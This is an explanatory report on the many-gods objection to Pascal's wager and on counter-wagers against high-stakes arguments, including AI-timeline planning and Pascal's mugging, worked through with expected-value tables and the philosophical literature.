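# Many-gods and counter-wager objections to decisions driven by high-stakes hypotheses

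## What is a leverage rule, and what is a counter-wager?

Pascal's wager is a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. It depends on how much a believer stands to gain, and hardly at all on how likely God is to exist. Philosophers have generally treated the many-gods objection as the most important reply. The objection is that Pascal left out other possible gods, some of whom could reward a different belief or punish the one he recommends.

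Both the argument and the reply also appear outside religion. When someone recommends an action because the stakes would be enormous if some hypothesis were true, a critic can look for a second hypothesis with stakes just as large, under which the same action does harm or a different action is right. In debates about AI, for instance, some people recommend planning for very powerful systems within a few years, even if a later date is more likely, because their work would matter most if the systems arrived early. Whether the reply works against their argument depends partly on arithmetic and partly on evidence. The arithmetic comes first because it determines what the evidence would have to show.

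### Expected value and leverage

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Alan Hájek's entry *Pascal's Wager* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a one-dollar bet on a fair coin that pays three dollars on heads. The player ends up either two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, so the expected value is 2 × ½ + (−1) × ½, or half a dollar more than not betting. If the prize were two dollars, the expected value would be zero, and the player would have no reason to prefer either option.

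According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing view is that a rational person picks the action with the highest expected value. The four main challenges to this view are infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Infinite value causes problems for Pascal's argument, as imprecise probabilities do for nearly every argument from high stakes.

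Leverage is how much difference an action makes if a given hypothesis is true. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the word this way in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The note splits the decision about when to spend resources into the probability of each scenario and a strategy's expected impact in that scenario, which it calls leverage. The leverage rule weights each hypothesis by its probability times the leverage one has under it. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives the same rule for AI planning, saying that in theory people should weigh the impact of their actions across every possible arrival date for advanced AI, each according to its likelihood.

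As a formula, for an action A and hypotheses numbered 1 to n:

EV(A) = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … + pₙ × Lₙ

Here p₁ is one's credence in the first hypothesis, and L₁ is the leverage of A under it, meaning how much better things go if one does A than if one does nothing, supposing that the hypothesis is true. The hypotheses must exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so that the credences add up to 1, and the action must not affect which of them is true. In this form, the leverage rule is ordinary expected value with inaction set at zero, so it needs no special principle about high stakes. But the sum includes every hypothesis, even those nobody has raised, and any L term can be negative.

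Suppose an action does 50 units of good if a hypothesis with a 10% probability is true, and 1 unit of good otherwise. Its expected value is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9. The unlikely hypothesis contributes 5 of the 5.9, or about 85%. A person deciding how to carry out the action therefore has good reason to think mostly about that hypothesis, and this part of the leverage argument is sound.

Suppose the other 90% includes a second hypothesis, also with a probability of 10%, under which the same action does 50 units of harm. That leaves 80% for the ordinary case, and the expected value becomes 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × (−50) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Multiplying the first hypothesis's probability by its stakes gives only the first term of this sum. The second term cancels it, leaving only the ordinary benefit. The action is still narrowly worth doing, but for a different reason from the one its advocate gave.

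People who use the rule in practice often work with a shortened version that doesn't allow for a negative term. For example, *Timelines to what?*, a post on the Substack of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, starts from a rough distribution of when the most important decisions about AI will fall, which it credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then multiplies the period before 2029 by three, on the grounds that work counts for more then, and the period after 2036 by one third. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so a person using them would give the most attention to the period before 2029, which started with 15%.

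The multipliers are guesses that, according to the post, may be "totally wrong". More important here, the rescaling works only because every multiplier is positive. If the work did harm in one of the periods, that period would need a negative multiplier, and a negative share of attention is meaningless. So the shortened version can help someone decide where to aim an effort already known to be good, but it cannot reveal that the effort is harmful in one of the periods, because its inputs assume that it isn't.

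### Two wagers

In this report, a wager is an argument for an action that relies more on the size of the stakes under one hypothesis than on that hypothesis's probability. Two wagers serve as examples throughout.

Pascal's wager is the third of several related arguments in Blaise Pascal's unfinished notes, which were published in 1670 as part of the *Pensées*. God either exists or does not, and a person must either wager for God, by taking up practices that foster belief until belief comes, or wager against. If God exists, those who wager for him gain an infinite reward. Pascal assumes that every other outcome is finite. Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for the finite outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the expected value of wagering for God as ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), which is infinite, and the expected value of wagering against as f₂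 × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite. Reason therefore requires wagering for God as long as p is above zero, however small. In terms of leverage, a single hypothesis determines the whole expected value, whatever its probability above zero.

Denis Diderot answered Pascal's wager in 1746 by saying that an imam could reason just as well in the same way. Once the decision table has a column for each of several gods, other gods can offer infinite prizes too.

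The other wager concerns AI timelines, which are beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution, or to take control from humans. The argument is that if it arrives within a few years, the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, will be higher, and few people will have worked on the problem beforehand. Each person's effort would then count for more, so people should give short timelines more weight in their plans than their probability alone would justify.

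Forethought reports this argument to dispute it. The argument resembles Pascal's in structure, but its stakes are finite, so the probability still matters, and a low enough probability would defeat the argument.

### Three kinds of opposition

A critic can raise three different considerations against a wager, and people confuse them in conversation. The first is a mirror hypothesis, under which the same action does about as much harm as it would do good if the original hypothesis were true. The second is a rival hypothesis, which has comparable stakes but rewards a different, incompatible action. The third is the ordinary loss from acting on a hypothesis that proves false. A counter-wager is a wager against the original action, based on a mirror or rival hypothesis.

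We can distinguish the three using the numbers from the earlier example. For the rival, suppose that a second action, B, does 50 units of good if a different hypothesis, which has a probability of 10%, is true. B does nothing under the original hypothesis, and otherwise does 1 unit of good, like the first action. For the ordinary cost, suppose that the first action loses 1 unit, instead of gaining 1 as before, whenever the original hypothesis is false.

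| What stands against the action | Sum for the action | Expected value | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 | 5.9 | Inaction, at 0 |
| A mirror hypothesis | 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × (−50) + 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 | Inaction, at 0 |
| A rival hypothesis | 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 5.8 | Action B, at 5.8 |
| An ordinary cost | 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (−1) | 4.1 | Inaction, at 0 |

The mirror hypothesis removes nearly all the value of acting. In the literature on Pascal, it takes the form of a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* credits this "perverse master" to Michael Martin. Punishment is not essential. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, Craig Duncan considers a god who saves unbelievers and annihilates believers. Nobody is tormented, but a person who wagers for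 Pascal's God loses a heaven they would otherwise have received. Because leverage measures the difference from doing nothing, this loss counts as harm on the same scale as the heaven Pascal offered.

A rival barely changes the value of the action, which stays at 5.8, but the action is no longer ahead of the alternatives. Inaction is still the worst choice on the list. So a critic who shows that Islam has as good a claim as Christianity has weakened the case for choosing Christianity but has not yet supported atheism. Similarly, a critic of short timelines who points to large opportunities in the longer run has given people a reason to do something else, but no reason to do nothing.

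The notes to the Stanford entry give two conditions for an alternative god to count as a rival. First, it must offer a reward of the same order, which is why Kali and Odin seem not to rival a God who offers infinite bliss. Second, the gods' demands must conflict. If some belief common to all the candidate religions is enough for salvation, a person can hold that belief and stop worrying about the details. The second condition matters a lot outside religion, where two policies that look like competitors are often possible together.

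Mirrors and rivals are more alike than the table suggests, because the table measures every action against inaction. Compared directly with B, the first action is 50 ahead under the original hypothesis, 50 behind under the rival one, and level otherwise. The overall difference between the two actions is then zero, and the rival has become a mirror. Whether a hypothesis is a rival or a mirror therefore depends on what one would do instead, so an argument for or against a wager is incomplete unless it names the alternative.

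An ordinary cost, by contrast, only lowers the value in the table from 5.9 to 4.1, and it would have to exceed 5.5 units in the ordinary case before inaction became the better choice. Pascal anticipated the objection about cost. His imaginary opponent says "I may perhaps wager too much", and he answers that the stake is finite while the prize is infinite. Duncan replaces the infinite prize with an arbitrarily large finite one and reaches much the same result, because the gains and losses of this life, divided by the size of the heavenly prize, are close enough to zero to ignore. Ordinary costs, such as Sunday mornings wasted in church, are therefore a weak objection to a wager with very large stakes.

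With finite stakes, the line between an ordinary loss and a rival hypothesis is less clear. *Timelines to what?* considers a person who might spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. If that person skips the degree because AI may come soon, and AI comes late, they have lost a useful qualification. If the loss is modest, it is an ordinary one. If the later years are when a well-trained official could have done the most good, the loss belongs under a rival hypothesis. The two descriptions differ only in the size of the loss, which one has to estimate.

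### Why small probabilities are a separate complaint

Many people who distrust arguments of this kind object instead that the probabilities are too small to count. Philosophers use "Pascal's mugging" for cases in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff dictates what to do. A strict atheist who gives God a probability of zero holds an extreme form of this objection, which stops Pascal's argument on the usual assumption that infinity times zero is zero. A many-gods critic can grant Pascal's God a respectable probability and still ask what the other gods would do.

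Counter-wagers concern the sign of an action's effect when the opposing hypothesis is a mirror, and the direction in which one should act when it is a rival. Neither kind depends on the probabilities being small. If both high-stakes hypotheses in the mirror example rise from 10% to 40%, the action's expected value is 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × (−50) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Little of the case for the action remains, though nobody thinks 40% is too small to act on. The large terms also cancel if there is instead a one-in-a-million chance of 5 million units of good and a one-in-a-million chance of equal harm. A policy of ignoring tiny probabilities would exclude both hypotheses in the second version and neither in the first.

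This matters for how people defend work on AI safety. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that a high probability of catastrophe does not by itself answer the charge of mugging, since what counts is the chance that a given person makes a difference. Thornley thinks this chance is substantial because the executives and policymakers who make the decisions are relatively easy to reach. If this is right, one positive term in the sum is large enough to take seriously. A critic can accept that and still suspect that the same efforts have a similar chance of making catastrophe likelier, because that possibility is a separate, negative term in the sum.

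## How do rival gods defeat a wager with an infinite reward?

Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as well as Pascal. If he is right, Pascal's argument favours Islam as strongly as Christianity. This doesn't show that an unbeliever may ignore both, which is the conclusion many critics have wanted. To reach it, they needed to raise the possibility of a god who prefers unbelievers, and the earliest example scholars have found in the debate about the wager dates from 1898.

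### From the imam to the perverse master

Complaints about invented beings go back slightly further than Diderot. In a French text that circulated secretly in manuscript by 1737 and reached print in 1743, a Chinese philosopher answers a Christian missionary. McKenna (2013), in *Réflexions sur l'argument de M. Pascal et de M. Locke*, explains that the anonymous author attacked Pascal's step from saying that reason cannot settle whether God exists to treating the question like a coin toss. The author replies that uncertainty about a question doesn't make its two answers equally likely, and that one has to weigh the arguments for each. Otherwise, McKenna adds, any imaginary monster, even Mickey Mouse, would have an even chance of existing. The complaint about equal chances applies to invented gods as much as to Pascal's, but it is not yet a many-gods objection, because no second god offers a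 prize.

*The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Decision Theoretic Response* (Pasternack, 2012) reports that Diderot and Voltaire both pointed out in the mid-eighteenth century that there is more than one religion to bet on. Their rival gods, like Pascal's, save their own followers. David Hume described a different sort of god in his dialogues on natural religion. He suggested that a deity offended by human folly would feel most sympathy for philosophical sceptics, who at least suspend judgement. Hume wasn't writing about the wager, but Duncan reports that the philosopher Jeff Jordan traces the first use of such a god against Pascal to the Victorian critic Leslie Stephen.

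Stephen's objection to the wager, in *Studies of a Biographer*, rests on the difference between acting and believing. If one piece of bread might be poisoned and a safe piece is available, even a minute chance of poison is a good reason to avoid the first piece, but no reason to believe it is poisonous. Pascal wants belief as well as caution. Stephen suggests that God may damn people for "deliberate self-deception", meaning that they talked themselves into a belief, even a belief in God, for which he had given them no evidence. Stephen then asks how likely it is that God rewards such belief rather than acting "on the opposite principle".

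Later versions dropped two features of this argument. Stephen's god objects to a way of acquiring a belief, so a person who grew up religious and never calculated anything would presumably be safe. Stephen also asks about relative chances, rather than claiming that the bare possibility of such a god refutes Pascal.

In 1983, Michael Martin described a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Other philosophers, including J. L. Mackie and Graham Oppy, have used similar gods against the wager. The perverse master needs no motive. Lacking one may make him harder to believe in, but in Pascal's calculation any probability above zero gives an infinite expected reward, so a lower probability doesn't weaken the objection.

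### From one god to three

Duncan uses tables to show which of these gods the unbeliever needs to defeat the wager. The table with one god is Pascal's, in which only wagering for God has infinite expected value. Duncan assumes that God annihilates unbelievers rather than tormenting them, so the table contains no negative infinities.

Diderot's point adds a column. One god now saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims.

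| | Christian-favouring god exists | Muslim-favouring god exists | No god exists | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Choose non-theism | finite | finite | finite | finite |

Pascal can no longer recommend Christianity over Islam, since both have infinite expected value. But a non-theist (the bottom row) still has no way to win an infinite reward in this table, and adding a hundred more gods who each save only their own followers would not change that. Someone who accepts the table should still choose a religion, even if they cannot use expected value to decide which.

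Adding hell to the table complicates this verdict but doesn't help the non-theist much. A Christian would then face infinite gain under one god and infinite loss under the other, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. A non-theist would face infinite loss under both. Hájek and Jackson point out in a different context, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, that an inequality cannot hold when one side is undefined, so expected value would no longer rank Christianity above non-theism. Comparing the two options column by column still would, because the Christian does infinitely better if the Christian-favouring god exists, and their outcomes differ only finitely in the other two columns.

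The non-theist might add a generous god who saves Christians, Muslims and non-theists alike, so that non-theism can also earn an infinite reward. Duncan thinks the wager's defender can plausibly reply that non-theism is still the riskier bet. The non-theist wins only if the generous god exists, while a Christian also wins if the Christian-favouring god exists.

So Duncan lets the non-theist replace the generous god with a sceptic-favouring one, who saves non-theists and annihilates theists.

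| | Christian-favouring god exists | Muslim-favouring god exists | Sceptic-favouring god exists | No god exists | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Choose non-theism | finite | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |

Each choice now wins under exactly one god, and all three have infinite expected value. Believing in the sceptic-favouring god would be a kind of theism, but the non-theist only has to give that god a probability above zero, and many philosophers hold that only contradictions should have a probability of exactly zero. Duncan calls this objection "ambitious" because its supporters claim that any probability above zero, however small, defeats the wager.

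### Why the options tie

The tie depends on how Pascal's modern readers treat infinity. They add a single positive value, ∞, to the ordinary numbers and place it above them all. Half of ∞ can't be finite, because doubling a finite number gives another finite number. It must therefore be ∞, the only positive infinite value available. For the same reason, multiplying ∞ by any probability above zero, even a billionth, gives ∞. Adding a finite amount also leaves ∞ unchanged, so the finite gains and losses in the table don't affect the comparison.

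Pascal needs this property to claim that the wager works however improbable God is. But the same property means that, in his argument, a good chance of heaven is worth no more than a terrible one.

Pascal's argument has a problem even without rival gods. Hájek and Jackson describe a person who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected value is ½ × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is infinite. A person who wagers for God only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery also has infinite expected value. Hájek argues that this may extend to anything a person might do. For example, an atheist has some chance of converting later, so by Pascal's arithmetic remaining an atheist for now already has the highest possible expected value. If that is right, Pascal's conclusion does not follow from his premises.

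It also means that the generous god in the previous section should have been enough for the non-theist. Under strict expected-value arithmetic, one infinite entry in the bottom row produces the tie, and the theist gains nothing from having two. Calling non-theism "riskier" assumes that the chance of winning matters even when the prize is infinite. A critic who accepts this assumption has a reason to introduce the sceptic-favouring god, but can no longer use the arithmetic that made that god's probability irrelevant.

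### The ecumenical reply

According to Hájek's notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a rival god damages the wager only if it offers an infinite reward and makes conflicting demands. Trivial differences of doctrine therefore don't count. Hájek's example is a believer who doesn't know God's favourite real number. This ignorance is harmless if God saves people whose belief is adequate in other respects.

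Jordan's reply to the many-gods objection works within these conditions. If the religions do conflict and nothing in the wager favours one over another, the person choosing is like Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The ass should obviously eat something, and Jordan says a person should likewise pick one of the theistic options and hope it is the right one. Philosophers call this version of the wager "ecumenical" because it recommends theism in general and no religion in particular. Someone who follows it accepts the two-gods table and acts on it.

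Hájek answers that the infinite reward might come from a "supreme pleasure machine" rather than a god. The machine would give infinite happiness to everyone, whatever they believe, so non-theists would have infinite expected value too. His other answer is that one of the gods might be Martin's perverse master, who rewards people for not wagering.

The pleasure machine is the weaker answer, because it works only if differences in probability don't matter. Suppose someone gives the Christian-favouring god a probability of 3%, the Muslim-favouring god 2% and the pleasure machine 4%, and assumes that at most one of them exists. The machine adds 4 percentage points to everyone's chance of infinite happiness, making it 7% for Christians, 6% for Muslims and 4% for non-theists, so theists still have a better chance than non-theists.

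A god who rewards only non-theists can reduce that lead. If such a god has a probability of 1%, the non-theist's chance rises to 5%. At 4%, it rises to 8%, which is more than either religion offers. The effect depends on whom the god rewards. In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy defines a "Very Perverse" god as one who rewards everyone except the people who wager specifically for him. He would reward Christians unless he was the god they had been worshipping. Such a god can help the non-theist no more than the pleasure machine does. The ecumenical reply cannot accommodate a god who turns away theists of every kind.

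Jordan would exclude such a god as an invention because no living religious tradition supports it. That argument relies on evidence, so the defender of the wager has to prove something that Pascal had hoped to leave unproved.

### SAFE BET and LONG SHOT

Duncan tests the ambitious objection with two lotteries. An urn holds a million marbles, one of them white and the rest black. A SAFE BET ticket pays a million dollars if someone draws a black marble, and a LONG SHOT ticket pays the same prize if someone draws the white one. Anyone offered a free choice between the tickets should take SAFE BET. If the prize rises to a trillion units of happiness, SAFE BET is an even clearer choice. Duncan then makes the prize infinite. Both tickets now have infinite expected value, so the usual rule of maximising expected value no longer favours either.

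He thinks it absurd to conclude that we should now be indifferent between the tickets. Hájek and Jackson report a similar example from Jackson and Rogers, in which one option gives a 0.9 chance of infinite value and another a 0.1 chance. They add that probability should matter more when the prize is infinite than when it is finite, because so much more is at stake.

If some principle explains why SAFE BET is better, it also applies to the gods. Duncan concludes that the non-theist then needs the sceptic-favouring god to be more probable than each of the other two. A tiny probability is not enough, because the holder of a LONG SHOT ticket also bets on a tiny probability.

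A critic can fairly reply that the absurdity shown by the lotteries comes from Pascal's own assumptions, since he put an infinite reward in the decision table and insisted that its probability didn't matter. This reply works against the argument as Pascal wrote it, which Hájek's notes describe as apparently invalid because Pascal never appeals to a further principle that would break ties. But a defender can add such a principle, and the ambitious objection has no force against a wager that includes it.

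George Schlesinger proposed the simplest principle in 1994: when several options have infinite expected value, a person should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. Joshua Golding proposed a similar rule that year, and Jordan later adopted one. Under this rule, SAFE BET is better than LONG SHOT, and wagering for God outright is better than tossing a coin to decide. In the three-gods table, a person should follow the most likely god. If two gods are tied as most likely, the rule doesn't determine which to follow.

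The rule makes very small differences in probability decisive. Golding says that the rational option is the one with the best chance of the infinite value, whatever finite values are at stake. A person who found one god a billionth more probable than another would therefore have to follow that god, even if that god's religion demanded a lifetime of hardship and the other's demanded almost nothing. Pascal would probably have accepted this, since he thought the goods of this life count for nothing beside salvation. But a defender who relies on the rule must be able to detect very small differences between the gods' probabilities.

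### Is the tie-breaking rule ad hoc?

Roy Sorensen objected that Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule is ad hoc, because its only support is that it gives the answer Schlesinger wanted. Hájek explains the complaint by contrasting the rule with maximising expected value, which has independent foundations. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain seemingly reasonable conditions behaves as if maximising expected value. Nobody had offered a comparable proof for Schlesinger's rule.

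The complaint has some force, but it also applies to the infinite reward. Continuity, one of the standard conditions, requires that if a person prefers C to B and B to A, there is some gamble between C and A that the person finds exactly as good as B. Let C be salvation, B one dollar and A nothing. For someone who values salvation infinitely, a gamble with any chance of it is better than the dollar and a gamble with no chance of it is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good and the condition fails. Critics who demand the usual foundations for the tie-breaker should make the same demand of Pascal's first premise, although Hájek himself denies that rational preferences have to be continuous.

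Paul Bartha tried to supply the missing foundation in 2007. He replaced ordinary utilities, which are measures of how good an outcome is, with relative utilities. These compare an outcome A with a better outcome B, starting from some base point Z:

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z))

If someone values staying at home at 0, a concert at 10 and a holiday at 40, the utility of the concert relative to the holiday is 10 / 40, or 0.25. This means the concert is exactly as good to them as a gamble with a 25% chance of the holiday and a 75% chance of staying at home. When goods are compared with salvation instead of the holiday, the fraction for salvation would be infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined, so Bartha works directly from preferences. Salvation has a utility of 1 relative to itself, and every finite good has a utility of 0 relative to salvation, because even the smallest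 chance of salvation is at least as good as the finite good.

All the infinities in the tables become ones, and all the finite entries become zeros. If God has probability p, wagering for him has an expected relative utility of p, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has p/2, and refusing has 0. SAFE BET scores 0.999999 and LONG SHOT 0.000001. In the three-gods table, each option's score is the probability of the god who rewards it. Schlesinger's rule now follows from maximising expected relative utility, so Bartha no longer needs to add it separately. This seems a sufficient answer to Sorensen, at least for readers who accept preferences that violate continuity.

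Another way to make probabilities count is to change the number that represents the value of salvation. Duncan prefers an arbitrarily large finite number. Other philosophers have used the hyperreal or surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite quantity is a smaller infinite quantity. Pascal wrote that adding a unit to infinity adds nothing, which fit his belief that salvation is the best thing possible. Adding one to a hyperreal or surreal infinity makes it larger, so using these numbers conflicts with that belief. Jackson and Rogers would rather give up the belief than stop preferring the 0.9 chance to the 0.1 chance.

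### Bartha's attempt to exclude the other gods

Relative utilities do not determine which god is most likely. Bartha also tried to show that the many-gods objection poses no additional problem once defenders have dealt with the other problems in Pascal's argument. Oppy examines this attempt in detail.

Bartha proposes that a person who lets the wager influence belief should end up with credences that are stable under that influence. His rule for adjusting them multiplies each god's current probability by the expected relative utility of wagering on that god, then divides by the average of that utility across all the wagers. A god gains probability if wagering on it has above-average utility and loses probability if the utility is below average.

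Suppose the candidates are a "jealous" god, who rewards only those who wager for him, and a "very nice" god, who rewards everyone. Each starts at 50%. Wagering on the jealous god earns the reward whichever god exists, so it scores 1. Wagering on the very nice god earns it only if that god exists, so it scores 0.5. The average is 0.75, and the jealous god's probability rises to 0.5 × 1 / 0.75, or about 67%. Repeating the calculation with the new probabilities raises it to 86%, then 98%, and further rounds bring it closer to certainty. Bartha argues that if the other candidates are generous, perverse or indifferent in various standard ways, a person whose credences remain stable when more gods are added should give all their credence to a jealous god, such as Pascal's. He was unsure whether other types of god might also pass this stability test.

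Oppy replies that the list of candidates is too short. He adds a "jealous cartel", a group of gods who each reward anyone who wagers on any member. If a person starts with equal credence in a lone jealous god, two members of a cartel, a very perverse god and a very nice god, Bartha's rule moves all the credence to the cartel. The larger the cartel, the harder it is for the lone god to end up with all the credence instead. A cartel member's attitude is easier to understand than a perverse god's, so it would be odd to admit the perverse god and exclude the cartel.

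A more basic problem with the rule is that it can raise a hypothesis's probability without new evidence. In the example of the jealous god and the very nice god, one hypothesis went from 50% to near certainty because it was the better one to bet on. Pascal's reader may be willing to revise beliefs for the sake of a reward, but a person who wants to know which god is likelier to exist learns nothing from the procedure.

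Oppy also considers a god who rewards virtue but withholds the reward from anyone who acts on Pascal's calculation, perhaps out of respect for intellectual integrity. This god is close to the one Stephen described in 1898. Bartha's rule cannot handle Oppy's god, because the rule adjusts credences by comparing wagers, and this god rewards people who refuse to wager. Relative utilities still apply, however. Wagering on the jealous god scores that god's probability, and virtuously refusing to wager scores the virtuous god's probability, so a person would have to decide which god is more likely to exist.

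## How exactly must opposing hypotheses balance when the stakes are finite?

A person who has to decide which of two gods is more likely also needs to know how much more likely it must be to justify acting on it. If the reward is infinite and the person uses a tie-breaking rule like Schlesinger's, any difference in probability is enough. If the reward is finite, the minimum difference depends on the size of the reward and the ordinary sacrifices that acting requires. The same calculation applies to non-religious wagers.

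### Duncan's inequality

Duncan replaces each ∞ in the three-god table with H, an arbitrarily large finite number that represents the value of heaven. A Christian receives H with probability p, the probability of the Christian-favouring god, and a non-theist receives H with probability q, the probability of the sceptic-favouring god. All their other outcomes are worldly gains and losses.

EV(Christianity) = p × H + w₁

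EV(non-theism) = q × H + w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ stand for the worldly outcomes of each choice, weighted by their probabilities. Subtraction gives:

EV(Christianity) − EV(non-theism) = (p − q) × H − (w₂ − w₁)

The last bracket is the worldly happiness a person can expect to give up by choosing Christianity. If we write c for this cost, Christianity has the higher expected value if and only if:

p − q > c / H

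The Muslim-favouring god saves neither of these two people, so he affects the comparison only through worldly outcomes. Someone choosing a religion would also have to compare non-theism with Islam, and Duncan thinks the same reasoning applies there. If religious belief makes a person happier, c is negative, and the wager can still succeed even when the sceptic-favouring god is very slightly more probable.

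Because H is arbitrarily large, c / H is arbitrarily close to zero, so for practical purposes the wager works if and only if p is greater than q. In Duncan's example, a Christian-favouring god has a probability of 0.00002 and a sceptic-favouring god has a probability of 0.00001. Someone with those credences should still choose Christianity, despite being almost certain that neither god exists.

Hájek has objected to giving heaven a finite value. God could always have made a heaven better than that, which seems inconsistent with his perfection, and rival sects could keep promising greater rewards than each other. Duncan replies that H only models the idea that salvation is incomparably better than worldly goods, so nobody should read it as a quantity. That reply is reasonable for heaven, but it isn't available when the stakes are a number of lives or days of happiness, because H is then a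 quantity and one has to put a figure on it.

### Larger stakes need a finer balance

Suppose an action loses 1 unit of good whatever happens, but produces 10¹⁵ units of good if a certain hypothesis is true. That hypothesis has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A mirror hypothesis, under which the action does 10¹⁵ units of harm, is 0.01% less likely than the first.

The difference between the two probabilities is 10⁻¹⁰ × 0.0001, or 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying it by 10¹⁵ gives 10 units. Subtracting the 1 unit the wager requires leaves 9, so the wager still has positive expected value.

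Without the mirror, the action would have been worth about 100,000 units. The mirror is 99.99% as likely as the original hypothesis and cancels 99.99% of that value, but what remains is still ten times the cost. The action is therefore still worth taking, though a critic who had found so close a match might well think the argument was over.

To defeat this wager, the mirror has to come within c / H of the original. Here c / H is 10⁻¹⁵, or 0.001% of the original hypothesis's probability. The margin shrinks as the stakes grow:

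| Stakes on each side (H) | Difference at which the action breaks even (c / H) | The same difference as a share of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10% |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1% |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.001% |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001% |

The decision therefore depends on a tiny difference in probability between two hypotheses that almost nobody believes. If the mirror were 0.01% more likely than the original instead of 0.01% less, the action with stakes of 10¹⁵ would have an expected value of −11 instead of 9, which would reverse the decision.

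With smaller stakes, a rough balance between the hypotheses can be enough for the critic to win. If 50 units are at stake on each side and acting uses up 1 unit, acting is worthwhile on average only if the original hypothesis is more than 2 percentage points likelier than its mirror. If the original is at 10% and its mirror at 9%, acting loses half a unit on average. But critics tend to use counter-wagers when the stakes look absurdly large, which is when a rough balance helps them least.

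Duncan's inequality also assumes that both gods offer the same heaven. If the good under the original hypothesis is H₁ and the harm under the mirror is H₂, the condition becomes p × H₁ − q × H₂ > c. The two hypotheses cancel when p × H₁ equals q × H₂, so their probabilities need to be equal only if H₁ and H₂ are equal. For example, a mirror half as likely as the original cancels it by doing twice as much harm.

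### Pascal's mugging

The knife edge became a well-known problem through *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a stranger demands five dollars. Unless he gets them, he says, he will use magic powers from outside our world, which he claims is a computer simulation, to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. Yudkowsky considers a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

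Yudkowsky argues that a threat can grow much faster than its probability falls, which is a problem for the obvious defence that bigger threats are less believable. Under Solomonoff induction, a standard formal account of probability, a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest computer program that describes it, and a short program can describe a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3.

Yudkowsky thinks the many-gods objection easily defeats Pascal's original wager because one can argue that the infinite rewards cancel, but finite threats don't cancel as easily. He worried about an AI that calculated every probability instead of dismissing some as silly. Unless the probabilities balanced exactly, "tiny differentials" between them would determine everything the AI did. By Duncan's inequality, the balance would have to hold to roughly one part in 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky left the problem open, adding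 that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the story into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with double its contents, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal refuses, saying that larger promises are harder to believe. The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have the power to grant any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he has this power and will keep any promise he makes, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

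That answer commits Pascal to a probability that no longer falls as the promise grows. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. The calculation contains no infinities, so doubts about infinite value don't give him a reason to refuse.

### The anti-mugger and the reversal test

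*Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post by Sanjay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a defence modelled on the many-gods objection. The mugger promises Pascal 10 quadrillion units of happiness, but an unseen "anti-mugger" may have decided to give him 100 quadrillion if he refuses. Sanjay sees no reason to favour the one who happens to be talking.

The post turns this into a general rule, the Reversal/Inconsistency Test. If an argument seems to support two incompatible actions equally well, Sanjay treats it as a Pascal's mugging and ignores it. One example is a claim that goblins will torment humanity unless people donate 90% of their income to Sanjay. Nothing suggests that donating would make the goblins less likely to appear rather than more likely.

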